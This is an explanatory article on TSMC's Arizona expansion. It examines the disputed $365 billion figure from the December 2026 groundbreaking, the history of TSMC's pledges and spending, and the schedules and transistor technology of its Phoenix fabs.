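# TSMC's additional $100 billion for chip plants in the United States

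## What was announced in Phoenix on 4 December 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest maker of chips designed by other companies. It still makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, but it is building a large factory complex in Phoenix, Arizona. On 4 December 2026, it held a groundbreaking ceremony there for its fifth Arizona chip factory. Its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, spoke of investing another $100 billion. President Donald Trump, a guest at the ceremony, then put TSMC's total investment at $365 billion.

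TSMC rejected that total the same day. "TSMC's official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion," the company wrote in an email, which Reuters quoted in *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A spokesperson added that Wei had already mentioned the $100 billion on an earnings call in July. Reuters then asked the White House about the difference, and an official reaffirmed $365 billion, which is $100 billion more than TSMC's figure.

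### What a foundry does

A chip is a small piece of silicon that can carry many billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm design advanced chips but own no factories to make them. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC sells no processors under its own name, which is one reason competing firms are willing to give it their designs.

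A chip factory, or fab, builds many copies of one circuit, layer by layer, on a wafer, a disc of silicon that is 300 millimetres across in advanced fabs. Machines lay a thin film on the wafer and coat it with a chemical that reacts to light. They project the pattern for one layer onto the coating through a system of lenses or mirrors, wash away part of the coating, and etch the film where it is no longer protected. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts electricity. The fab repeats such cycles for dozens of layers, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring above them, which takes months for an advanced wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. Finally, the manufacturer tests the chips and saws the wafer apart.

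Some of the chips will not work. The share that do is the yield, and it largely decides whether a fab makes money, because a wafer costs about the same to process however many good chips come off it. If fatal defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, then a chip of area A escapes them all with probability

Y = e^(−A·D).

If D is 0.1, for example, a phone-sized chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of about 90%, and a wafer gives roughly 580 good chips out of 640. A large AI processor of 8 square centimetres has a yield of about 45%, or 29 good chips out of 65. Designers reduce this loss by switching off the faulty parts of a big chip and selling it with the rest working. Yield is also the usual test of whether a new fab abroad can match an old one at home. TSMC's first Phoenix fab has been in volume production (regular output for customers) since late 2024, with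 yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional 100 Billion Investment in Arizona*.

That fab uses a process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, that TSMC calls N4. Newer nodes include N3, N2 and A14. N4 stands for 4 nanometres and A14 for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres. Node names were once based on measurements, but they have long been version numbers that don't give the size of any particular part of the transistor. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area or does the same computation with less power, and it usually costs more per wafer. Advanced packaging follows the wafer stage and joins several chips, often with memory, into one unit with very dense connections.

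AI companies depend on TSMC because the processors that train and run large models need new nodes, big chips and advanced packaging together. TSMC makes the great majority of these processors, including Nvidia's and AMD's. Samsung and Intel also run foundries at comparable nodes, but have far less outside business. A company that designs its own AI chip to avoid Nvidia therefore usually still competes with Nvidia for TSMC's wafers. When TSMC raised its planned US investment in July, US scholars pointed out to Taiwan's Central News Agency that the vast majority of advanced chips are still made in Taiwan (中央社, *台積電加碼投資 美學者：助經營台灣和川普政府關係*, 2026).

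### The ceremony

The White House and TSMC had confirmed in late November that Trump would attend, according to PBS News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026). The guests were mostly TSMC customers, including Apple's executive chairman, Tim Cook, and the chief executives of AMD (Lisa Su), Broadcom (Hock Tan) and Qualcomm (Cristiano Amon). Trump also greeted the head of the memory maker Micron, the UN ambassador, Mike Waltz, and an Arizona congressman, Abe Hamadeh, according to The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026).

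Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not attend, although the Phoenix site makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. The day before, senators had questioned him for three hours about Nvidia chips diverted to China. An Nvidia spokesperson said that Huang was in California on company business, as 黃 (2026) reported in *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*. Huang sent a written statement praising the expansion. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, had a scheduling conflict and sent the lieutenant governor-elect.

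On 4 December, TSMC started construction of the fifth fab and formally dedicated its South Campus. Neither event brought a new factory into operation. EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC's Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026) gives the South Campus's area as about 900 acres. The original campus covers a little over 1,100 acres, according to TSMC, which now treats the two as a single 2,000-acre site. The company plans to make chips on the site at nodes from N4 to A14 and to package them there.

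*TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Wei opened the event. The fullest account of his remarks is in Chinese, in 愛傳媒's *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (2026), so his English wording has to be inferred from a translation. According to that account, Wei recalled standing with Trump at the White House in March 2025, when he added $100 billion to an existing $65 billion, for a total of $165 billion. He then said he had come to announce a further $100 billion. He joked that he had to add another $100 billion each time he met the president, said this was a lot of money, and made a sour face at Trump.

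Trump said he had just heard that the country was getting another $100 billion, which had made the trip worthwhile, and that the total had risen from $265 billion to $365 billion. He wondered aloud why TSMC did not round it up to $400 billion, then said he did not want to look as if he were applying pressure.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had evidently prepared for the lower number. Early in his remarks, Trump called Lutnick up to speak, and Lutnick twice gave the investment as $265 billion while praising the trade deal with Taiwan behind it. Trump said "365" in his ear, and Lutnick apologised to the audience and corrected the figure.

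The speech lasted nearly half an hour. Trump compared the project with several famous American undertakings, including the Hoover Dam and the Panama Canal, and said it was five times the size of all of them combined. Faisal writes that Trump then went outside and broke ground with a gold-painted shovel.

### Whether the $100 billion was new

Several outlets reported the $100 billion as new investment. Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, for Fox Business, put the potential total at $365 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*, wrote that the investment came on top of the $265 billion already committed. IT之家's Chinese-language article *台积电回应"对美投资追加1000亿美元* (2026) contradicted this, reporting that Wei had only recalled the July pledge and that Trump had counted it a second time.

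These accounts cannot all be right about what Wei said, and the first group is probably closer. Reuters, whose reporter was in Phoenix, also wrote that Wei had announced an additional $100 billion, and 愛傳媒 quotes him as saying that he had come to do so. IT之家 was rewriting other outlets' coverage from a distance. But even if Wei announced the money, it was not necessarily new. In 愛傳媒's account, he added the $100 billion to a running total of $165 billion, which gives TSMC's official figure of $265 billion. He seems to have counted from the total before July and presented July's pledge to the president in person, as the sequel to their meeting in March 2025.

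Trump started from a different total. Before the ceremony he had promoted the project online as a $265 billion plan, according to *Trump touts TSMC's $265bn US chip plan, announced in July* (2026), an AI-written article from News Made Clear, a site that tracks his posts. Lutnick used the same figure. Anyone who added "another $100 billion" to it would get $365 billion.

| Step | TSMC's total | White House's total |
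|---|---|---|
| Plans before March 2025 | $65 billion | $65 billion |
| March 2025, at the White House: $100 billion more | $165 billion | $165 billion |
| July 2026, on an earnings call: $100 billion more | $265 billion | $265 billion |
| 4 December 2026, in Phoenix | $265 billion | $365 billion |

The two sides agree on every row of the table except the last. The White House published the $165 billion figure in *Another Historic Investment Secured Under President Trump* (2025). Wei announced the additional $100 billion on 16 July 2026, as Focus Taiwan reported in *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce published its own announcement, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

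The July and December announcements can also be compared by counting plants, which does not depend on anyone's wording. According to the Commerce document, July's $100 billion was to pay for four more facilities, bringing the Phoenix site to 12 chip and packaging plants. In Phoenix in December, Trump described the South Campus as about four more fabs on top of six fabs and two packaging plants already planned. That also makes 12, the number Reuters gave after the ceremony, so he was describing the $265 billion plan but giving its price as $365 billion. At July's rate, another $100 billion should pay for roughly four further plants, and nobody has said where they would be or what they would make.

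### The two press releases

According to Evertiq's summary, *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026), TSMC's release for the event describes the fifth fab, the enlarged site and the nodes but gives no new total. It calls the expansion a "multi-hundred-billion-dollar" initiative, which could mean either $265 billion or $365 billion. A company launching a new $100 billion programme would be unlikely to omit the figure from its own announcement, though TSMC may have chosen the phrase to avoid embarrassing its guest. In addition to its email to Reuters, TSMC told Taiwan's Central News Agency and the *Arizona Republic*, when they asked directly, that the total was still $265 billion.

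The White House published *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026) on the evening of 5 December, about a day after Reuters had carried TSMC's correction. The administration kept the higher figure, crediting Trump with securing a $365 billion commitment from TSMC, according to 找新聞's *川普宣布台積電擴大投資美國3650億美元* (2026), and called this the largest foreign direct investment in US history. Its description of the site was vaguer than the one from July. EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) summarizes it as several chip factories and advanced packaging facilities, with more jobs than TSMC projects. The Commerce Department also posted the $365 billion total, 黃 reports. But on the evening of the ceremony, the latest formal statement from its standards institute, NIST, still gave $265 billion, according to EconoTimes'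 *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026).

On this evidence, $265 billion is the figure to use. A pledge is a publicly stated intention to invest, which may have no schedule or legal force, and TSMC is best placed to say how much it intends to invest. The company also had good reasons to keep quiet, since it depends on the administration for its treatment under US tariffs, and contradicting a president on the day of his visit would be awkward. But its shares trade in Taipei and New York, and investors would want to know about $100 billion of unplanned spending, so leaving a false total uncorrected was also risky. The White House has offered no breakdown of the higher number.

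Wei's remark on stage may not have been entirely a joke. TSMC may have discussed a later expansion with the administration without being ready to commit to it. Good evidence of this would be a stock exchange filing that gives a higher total, board approval of money for plants beyond the 12, a revised Commerce document that lists extra facilities, or purchases of land beyond the 2,000 acres. Officials repeating the $365 billion figure would not add to the evidence, since they may all be relying on the same remark.

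Neither side had changed its figure by 7 December. Wei could do so at TSMC's next quarterly earnings call, which is normally in mid-January.

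## The pledges since 2020 and the money spent so far

The $265 billion TSMC has pledged for Arizona is the fifth total it has given in a little over six years. The first was $12 billion, for a single fab. Each total includes the earlier ones, so adding them together would count the same money more than once.

| Date | Total | What it was to pay for | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One 5 nm fab making 20,000 wafers a month | Company plan |
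| December 2022 | About $40 billion | Two fabs, at N4 and 3 nm, making over 600,000 wafers a year | Company plan |
| April 2024 | Over $65 billion | Three fabs, the third at 2 nm or newer | Company plan, linked to a proposed federal grant |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre | Statement of intention |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | "Four or more" further plants, for wafers at 2 nm and below and for packaging | Announcement on an earnings call |

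### How firm each pledge was

The plan TSMC announced in May 2020 was the smallest of the pledges and in some ways the most precise (TSMC, 2020). The company intended to start construction in 2021, begin production in 2024 and spend about $12 billion from 2021 to 2029. It called this "total spending", including capital expenditure (spending on land, buildings and equipment). The figure therefore seems to have covered some running costs too. TSMC also cited a mutual understanding that the federal government and Arizona would support the project, so it evidently did not expect to pay for everything itself.

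By December 2022 the total had more than tripled. TSMC (2022) announced the increase at a ceremony in Phoenix for the arrival of the first chipmaking equipment, which President Joe Biden attended. The two fabs together were to make about 50,000 wafers a month, two and a half times the original plan. The cost rose faster than capacity, probably in part because the second fab was for a newer node, which needs more expensive equipment.

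In April 2024 TSMC (2024) added a third fab and described the whole $65 billion as capital expenditure. At the same time, it announced a "non-binding preliminary" agreement with the US Department of Commerce on a federal grant, and noted that its investments abroad also need Taiwan's approval. The department later made the award final, and its standards institute, NIST, described the project as the same three fabs, with capital expenditure of more than $65 billion. The first $65 billion is the firmest part of the total because the department pays the grant as TSMC reaches agreed milestones, which gives the company a financial reason to finish those three fabs.

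TSMC announced the next $100 billion without such an agreement. TSMC (2025) described an "intention" to expand and a total it expected to reach. Wei said the plan rested on the success of the first fab, strong customer partnerships and "needed government support". TSMC still called the expansion an intention in its annual report for 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce used stronger language in July 2026, writing that TSMC had "agreed to expand" its "original $65 billion investment commitment".

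### The July 2026 announcement

Trump spoke about the latest expansion before TSMC did. On 1 July, Fox Business quoted him as saying that the company would double the size of its Arizona operations. TSMC had not confirmed this, and Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that any news of additional expansion abroad should come from the company, Focus Taiwan reported. Wei announced the $100 billion about two weeks later. The announcement bore out Trump's remark, which is a reason not to dismiss his December figure of $365 billion out of hand. But TSMC rejected that figure the same day, whereas it had stayed silent after his July remark.

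Wei announced the additional $100 billion in his prepared remarks on 16 July, according to the transcript of TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He said it would pay for several more fabs for 2-nanometre and newer technologies, and for advanced packaging plants, to meet several years of demand from US customers. He gave only the increase, but UBS analyst Sunny Lin worked out the total of $265 billion in a question, and Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, repeated it. This may explain why the Associated Press wrote that the pledge "appears" to bring the total to $265 billion in *Taiwan computer chipmaker TSMC pledges another $100B to expand US chipmaking capacity* (2026), carried by ABC News.

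Wei was also vague about the number of new plants. He first answered "Many", then said there would probably be four or more. When Lin asked whether that combined the front end and back end, the industry's terms for making wafers and packaging chips, Wei said yes. Focus Taiwan's report that day described four additional wafer fabs plus packaging plants. The transcript is the better evidence, and it fits the US government's count of 12 plants in all. TSMC has not said how many of the four will make wafers, so outsiders cannot yet work out how much chipmaking capacity the latest $100 billion would buy.

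The $265 billion plan has no final year, unlike the 2020 plan, which was to end in 2029. When two analysts asked Wei when TSMC would spend the money, he said the schedule would depend on the market and on customers' demand. "We do have a plan," he told Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna, an investment firm, but he gave no firm schedule, saying that TSMC was moving as fast as it could. The chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, declined to forecast capital expenditure for 2027 and 2028, saying only that spending over the next three years would be "even more significantly higher" than over the past three.

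Some of Wei's later comments suggest that the full plan will take a long time. On the next earnings call, in October, he said TSMC would build 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years and another five or six abroad, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese report with a partial transcript. At the end of 2025, TSMC Arizona had one fab in production, a second built but not fully equipped, and a third under construction. That left nine of the 12 plants to start. Since TSMC is also building in Japan and Germany, five or six foreign plants would not be enough to complete the Phoenix site, and the last few there will probably come later than "the next few years".

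Wei also said in October that TSMC had sent a team to assess Texas for expansion. The company has not said how much a Texas project would cost or whether it would count towards the $265 billion. Its December email to Reuters gave that figure for Arizona specifically, so plants in Texas could add to TSMC's US total.

### Capital for the Arizona subsidiary

TSMC owns the Phoenix site through a subsidiary, TSMC Arizona. To finance construction, the parent company can put new share capital into the subsidiary, which is called a capital injection. The parent's board and Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs must both approve an injection first. The injection only moves money within the group. TSMC Arizona then spends it on buildings and machines, possibly over several years.

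The ministry's list of approvals is the clearest public record of how much capital TSMC has sought permission to send to the United States. Newtalk published the list from a Central News Agency report in *台積電赴美投資核准達440億美元* (2026).

| Approval by Taiwan | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 (two approvals) | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| March 2023 | $3.5 billion | $7 billion |
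| September 2023 | $4.5 billion | $11.5 billion |
| June 2024 | $5 billion | $16.5 billion |
| September 2024 | $7.5 billion | $24 billion |
| July 2026 | $20 billion | $44 billion |

Newtalk reports seven approvals, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026) reports six. The counts probably differ because the ministry gave two approvals in December 2020, first for $30 million to set up the subsidiary and then for almost $3.5 billion to expand it. Both reports give the same dollar total.

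The $44 billion is about 17% of the $265 billion pledge, but the ministry pointed out that it reviews the subsidiary's share capital, not all of TSMC's spending in the United States. The amount spent could be higher, because TSMC Arizona has also issued bonds, receives federal grants and earns revenue from its first fab. It could also be lower, because an approval sets a limit and does not show that the parent has paid. In May 2026, for example, the board of TSMC (2026) authorised an injection of "not more than US$20 billion". The ministry approved it on 2 July, and TSMC Arizona is unlikely to have spent all of it by December.

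Capital injections follow pledges only loosely. Taiwan approved no new capital for the subsidiary between September 2024 and July 2026, though in that time TSMC raised its pledge by $100 billion and started building its third fab. TSMC also applied to inject the $20 billion before Wei announced the second $100 billion. Focus Taiwan reports that the $20 billion is for one wafer fab and one advanced packaging plant, so it belongs to the earlier plans rather than the July pledge. At its first meeting after that pledge, on 11 August, the board approved no injection into TSMC Arizona, according to the resolutions that TSMC (2026) published. The ministry expects more applications because it has approved far less than TSMC has pledged.

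The board also approves capital appropriations, which are much larger than the injections and easy to confuse with them. An appropriation is permission to order equipment and construction for the whole group. The board approved four in 2026, totalling about $146.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC's 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). TSMC will spend this money over several years, as suppliers deliver machines and builders finish work. The November appropriation was $40.9 billion, of which the largest part, about $19.4 billion, is for advanced manufacturing equipment, and $10.8 billion is for property and leased assets. These categories don't separate Arizona from Taiwan, so the appropriations can't be compared with the pledge either.

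### What TSMC has spent

The property, plant and equipment that the group owns is a better guide to money already spent. TSMC's main balance sheet gives a single figure for the whole group, but the company also publishes unconsolidated accounts that cover the parent company alone. Subtracting the parent's figure from the group's gives a rough figure for the subsidiaries.

At the end of 2025, TSMC's consolidated balance sheet showed property, plant and equipment of NT$3,692 billion. The parent company's separate balance sheet showed NT$2,992 billion. The difference is about NT$700 billion, or $22 billion at NT$32 to the US dollar. TSMC Arizona owned only part of this, because other subsidiaries have fabs in Japan, China and Washington state.

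This limit applies to the book value of the Arizona plants, not to what TSMC has paid for them. Book value falls each year as equipment ages, and international rules allow a company to subtract government grants from the recorded cost of a plant. The plants could therefore have cost several billion dollars more than their book value, or possibly over ten billion more if TSMC also subtracts US tax credits. Even so, TSMC had probably spent well under $65 billion in Arizona by the end of 2025. When it added the first of the two $100 billion increases, it had not yet used up its April 2024 pledge, and it may not have done so now.

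Low spending so far is to be expected and doesn't mean that TSMC has broken its word. It pays for a fab over several years, and much of the cost comes late, when it installs the machines. At the end of 2025 it was still fitting out the second fab and had only recently started building the third. The fab it promised in 2020 is in production. But almost all the spending in the large totals is still to come, so the rate at which TSMC can spend matters more than the latest total it has announced.

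That rate has risen quickly. TSMC's capital expenditure worldwide was $40.9 billion in 2025, and its first forecast for 2026 was $52–56 billion, according to SEMIVISION, a chip-industry newsletter. In July the company raised the forecast to $60–64 billion. It kept that forecast on 15 October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC spent $15.7 billion in the second quarter and $13.8 billion in the third, according to the July transcript and 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026).

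The whole Arizona pledge is more than four times what TSMC expects to spend worldwide in 2026. Huang put 70–80% of the 2026 budget into advanced manufacturing processes, about 10% into specialty technologies, and the remaining 10–20% into packaging, testing, mask making and other uses. (Masks carry the patterns that a fab prints on wafers.) He did not divide the budget by country, so any figure for Arizona's share is an assumption.

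### How long $265 billion would take

If TSMC spent 30% of its capital expenditure in Arizona each year, the state would receive $18.6 billion a year, based on yearly spending of $62 billion, the middle of the 2026 forecast. At that rate, $265 billion would take about 14 years to spend. The 30% is only a starting assumption, as TSMC has not given a percentage.

The calculation so far treats the whole $265 billion as unspent. A more general version is

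T = (265 − S) / (f × K),

where S is the amount already spent in Arizona, K is TSMC's yearly capital expenditure, f is the share of K that goes to Arizona, and T is the number of years left. The money amounts are in billions of dollars.

The amount already spent is uncertain, but the capital approvals give two possible values. The lower is $24 billion, the total that Taiwan had approved before July 2026. The higher is $44 billion, which assumes that TSMC Arizona has also spent the latest $20 billion. Subtracting these from the pledge leaves $241 billion and $221 billion, which would take 13 and 12 years respectively to spend at the original rate. The difference is small because even $44 billion is a small part of the pledge.

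The yearly rate of spending matters much more. Analysts expect TSMC to spend more in 2027 than in 2026. 华尔街见闻 cites an average forecast of $75 billion from a Bloomberg survey, and forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS. The table below uses some of these figures and rounds the results to whole years.

| Assumed yearly spending in Arizona | Nothing deducted | $24 billion deducted | $44 billion deducted |
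|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of $62 billion = $12.4 billion | 21 years | 19 years | 18 years |
| 30% of $62 billion = $18.6 billion | 14 years | 13 years | 12 years |
| 30% of $75 billion = $22.5 billion | 12 years | 11 years | 10 years |
| 30% of $90 billion = $27 billion | 10 years | 9 years | 8 years |
| 40% of $90 billion = $36 billion | 7 years | 7 years | 6 years |

A 30% share of the spending for Arizona seems possible but a little generous, and 40% would need a clear shift away from Taiwan. At the end of 2025, all the subsidiaries together held only about 19% of the group's property, plant and equipment by book value, but TSMC built up most of that property before its large US expansion. Wei's October figures are a better guide to future spending. If TSMC builds 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, roughly 30% of the new plants will be abroad. Some of those will be outside the United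 States, which would lower Arizona's share, but a plant in Arizona probably costs more than the same plant in Taiwan, which would raise it.

TSMC's budget could also keep growing after 2027. If it started at $62 billion and grew by 15% a year, with Arizona still receiving 30%, TSMC would spend the remaining $241 billion in a little under eight years. By the eighth year, its worldwide capital expenditure would be about $165 billion, four times what it spent in 2025. That isn't impossible for a company whose budget has just risen by half in a year, but it would require the AI boom to last well into the 2030s.

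These are estimates of how long the money would take to spend, and the buildings could follow a different schedule. TSMC might build the shells of several fabs early and install machines only when customers place orders. Higher construction costs could also use up the $265 billion before all 12 plants were ready, and lower costs could leave some unspent. It is also not entirely clear what the total covers. In July, Lin called the $265 billion "CapEx" and nobody on the call corrected her, but TSMC usually says "investment", which could include other costs, as the $12 billion did in 2020. A broader definition would let TSMC reach the total sooner.

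Even with these adjustments, the spending would still take years to complete. To spend the remaining $241 billion before Trump leaves office in January 2029, TSMC would have to invest more than $110 billion a year in Arizona, nearly twice its worldwide budget for 2026. The extra $100 billion in the White House's total would add more than five years at the original rate of $18.6 billion a year.

Wei said in July that he expected demand to be very strong until about 2029 or 2030, though he was not sure whether it would dip along the way. Even in the fastest case in the table, TSMC would still be spending the $265 billion in 2033. Wei has said that the schedule depends on demand, and TSMC would have to decide on much of the spending for years that his forecast does not cover.

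## The fabs, their technology and their schedule

When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab in December 2026, only the first was making chips for customers. The second was nearly a year from production, and the third and fourth were under construction.

| Fab | Node | Start of construction | State in December 2026 | First target for output | Latest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | 2021 | In volume production | 2024 | Met in late 2024 |
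| Second | N3 | 2022 | Built, with tools going in | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | April 2025 | Under construction | End of the decade | End of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | By April 2026 | In early construction | None | None |
| Fifth | A14, according to Trump | December 2026 | Ground just broken | None | None |
| Sixth | Newer than A16 | Not started | Planned | None | None |

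On its April 2025 earnings call, TSMC said its third and fourth fabs would use N2 and A16, and its fifth and sixth would use newer technologies. Any fabs from the July 2026 pledge will come after these six and make chips at 2 nanometres or below.

### From groundbreaking to volume production

A fab starts as an ordinary but very large building project. Builders lay foundations that damp vibration, put up the shell, and add plants for power, gases and very pure water. Inside the shell they fit out the cleanroom, a hall kept almost free of dust because one tiny particle can ruin a chip. TSMC says the cleanrooms of its first three Arizona fabs are each about twice the size of a typical one. It started building the first fab in spring 2021 and celebrated the arrival of the first chipmaking machines, known as tools, in December 2022. The shell and a usable part of the cleanroom therefore took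 about 20 months.

Next, technicians move in the tools, connect each one to power, chemicals and exhaust, and calibrate it. At the 2022 ceremony, TSMC thanked suppliers including ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. Once every step has at least one tool, engineers can send test wafers down the whole line. They compare the results with those of a fab in Taiwan that already runs the same node, and adjust the tools until the results match. Engineers may wait months for a wafer to finish before they see the full effect of a correction.

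Customers then have to qualify their designs on the new line, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes. The fab starts to ramp up only after that, adding tools and starting more wafers each month. TSMC's date for volume production is when the ramp begins, and a fab may need another year or more to reach full capacity.

The first fab took roughly three and a half years to go from the start of construction to volume production, including about two years after the first tools arrived. TSMC has not published dates that would separate tool installation from qualification.

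### The first and second fabs

The first fab fell behind schedule and then caught up. In 2020 TSMC planned to begin 5-nanometre production there in 2024, and it later switched to N4, an improved version of the same technology. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, postponed production to 2025 because the company could not find enough workers skilled in installing the tools. NIST also expected high-volume production by the first half of 2025. Production began in late 2024, within the original schedule, although TechSpot puts the start in January 2025.

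TSMC has changed its plans for the second fab more often. In December 2022 it promised 3-nanometre chips from 2026. In January 2024 Liu pushed this back to 2027 or 2028, saying that TSMC had not decided which technology to use there and that the choice depended partly on US government incentives. Three months later, when the government proposed its grant, TSMC added 2-nanometre technology to its plans for the fab, according to NIST. TSMC now planned to start production in 2028.

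Demand for AI chips then shortened the delay. In January 2026 Wei moved production up to the second half of 2027, saying that American customers had urged TSMC to go faster, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). In October he narrowed this to the third quarter, slightly earlier than planned, in the transcript published by 华尔街见闻. The second fab is ahead of its 2024 schedule but about a year behind its 2022 one. TSMC now describes it as an N3 fab and has assigned N2 to the third fab.

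TSMC finished the building in 2025, GeekRadar reports. Institutional investors expected the company to finish installing equipment in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). That was too optimistic, since Wei said in October that TSMC was still moving tools in. TSMC therefore has 9 to 11 months to finish the installation and qualify the line. The schedule is tight but believable, because TSMC can start qualifying the line before every tool is in place and now has a trained workforce next door.

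TSMC does not normally add capacity to a node that has reached its target, Wei said in October, but it is making an exception for N3. It plans to open a new 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, in the first half of 2027 and another there a year later. A 3-nanometre fab in Japan is due in 2028. The second Arizona fab should begin production only months after the first new Tainan fab, although TSMC has made N3 chips in Taiwan since 2022.

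A shortage of tools could still cause delays. In July Wendell Huang said that TSMC did not "foresee any bottlenecks" in its expansion, according to TSMC's call transcript. By October he described equipment supply as tight but said TSMC worked with suppliers well in advance. The company had nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide, so its Phoenix fabs need tools that its other sites and other chipmakers also need.

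### The third and fourth fabs

TSMC broke ground on the third fab in late April 2025, on the 100th day of Trump's second term, with Lutnick present (Evertiq, *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab*, 2025). TSMC set the target of producing chips there by the end of the decade in 2024. In October 2025, Wei told investors that TSMC was preparing to bring N2 and newer nodes to Arizona faster because of AI demand, according to a press report copied in SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. But he gave no new date, and GeekRadar reports that TSMC's website still listed the old one in December 2026.

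Construction progress gives a better idea of when the third fab might open. TSMC planned to start installing tools before the end of 2026, according to Construction Owners, a trade publication. That would be about 20 months after groundbreaking, the same as at the first fab. If installation and qualification again took two years, volume production would begin around the end of 2028. N2 could take longer, since its transistors are new to the Phoenix workforce, but TSMC would still have about a year to spare. TSMC began making N2 chips in volume in Taiwan in late 2025, so Arizona would be about three years behind.

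AMD has said it plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC server processors on the 2-nanometre process in Phoenix, according to GeekRadar. AMD already sells processors of this generation, so the design should not delay the third fab. The company has given no date for the Arizona-made versions.

In April 2025, TSMC expected to begin building the fourth fab that year if it received the permits, but in January 2026 it was still waiting for them, Focus Taiwan reported. By late April 2026 it had started the "initial stages of construction" on the fourth fab and the first packaging plant, a spokesperson confirmed in Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The fourth fab would reach volume production in late 2029 if it took as long as the first, or in early 2031 if it took as long as TSMC now plans for the second.

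### How the transistors differ

A transistor has a channel that carries current and a gate that switches the current on and off. N4 and N3 use fin field-effect transistors (FinFETs), in which the channel is a thin upright fin of silicon and the gate covers its top and both sides. N3 fits more transistors into the same area than N4. The gate has less control at the bottom of the fin, where the fin joins the silicon below, so a little current leaks through even when the transistor is off. This leakage gets harder to suppress as the channel gets shorter.

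N2 replaces the fin with a stack of horizontal silicon sheets, called nanosheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides. The transistor leaks less and can run at a lower voltage. Designers can also make the sheets wider for speed or narrower to save power, whereas in a FinFET they can only add or remove whole fins. But nanosheets are harder to make, because the fab has to grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etch away the silicon-germanium, and fill the narrow gaps with gate material.

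A16 uses N2's nanosheet transistors but puts the power lines on the back of the wafer. In most chips, the power lines share the layers above the transistors with the signal wires. Moving them to the back leaves more room for signal wires on the front and shortens the path of the current, which suits the large chips in AI data centres that use a lot of power.

A14 uses second-generation nanosheet transistors. Wei said on the July call that it will be 10–15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed, and will fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area. The first version of A14 leaves the power lines on the front of the chip. TSMC plans to move them to the back in A12, a variant due in 2029. A13, due the same year, shrinks the area of A14 designs by about 6%.

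TSMC was still developing A14 in July. Wei reported a yield of close to 90% on a 256-megabit memory circuit, which engineers use as an early test of a new process. Such a circuit is small and regular, so the result is encouraging but only weak evidence of the yields to expect on a large AI processor. TSMC plans to begin risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. In risk production, it makes the first runs of customers' chips before it has fully qualified the process.

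### The fifth fab and 1.4-nanometre chips

Trump said at the ceremony that the fifth fab would make the world's first 1.4-nanometre chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *台积电美国第五座晶圆厂奠基* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on US and British media. TSMC's announcement included A14 among the nodes planned for the Phoenix site but did not assign it to a particular fab or give a year, according to Evertiq and GeekRadar. The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) also reports that the fifth fab will make 1.4-nanometre chips, but does not say they will be the first.

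The fifth fab may well make A14 chips. Since April 2025, TSMC has planned to use it for a process newer than A16, and A14 is the obvious candidate. AMD's Lisa Su said in TSMC's announcement that the expansion would bring A14 to the United States and that AMD looked forward to being among the first to use it. The claim that these will be the world's first 1.4-nanometre chips is almost certainly wrong.

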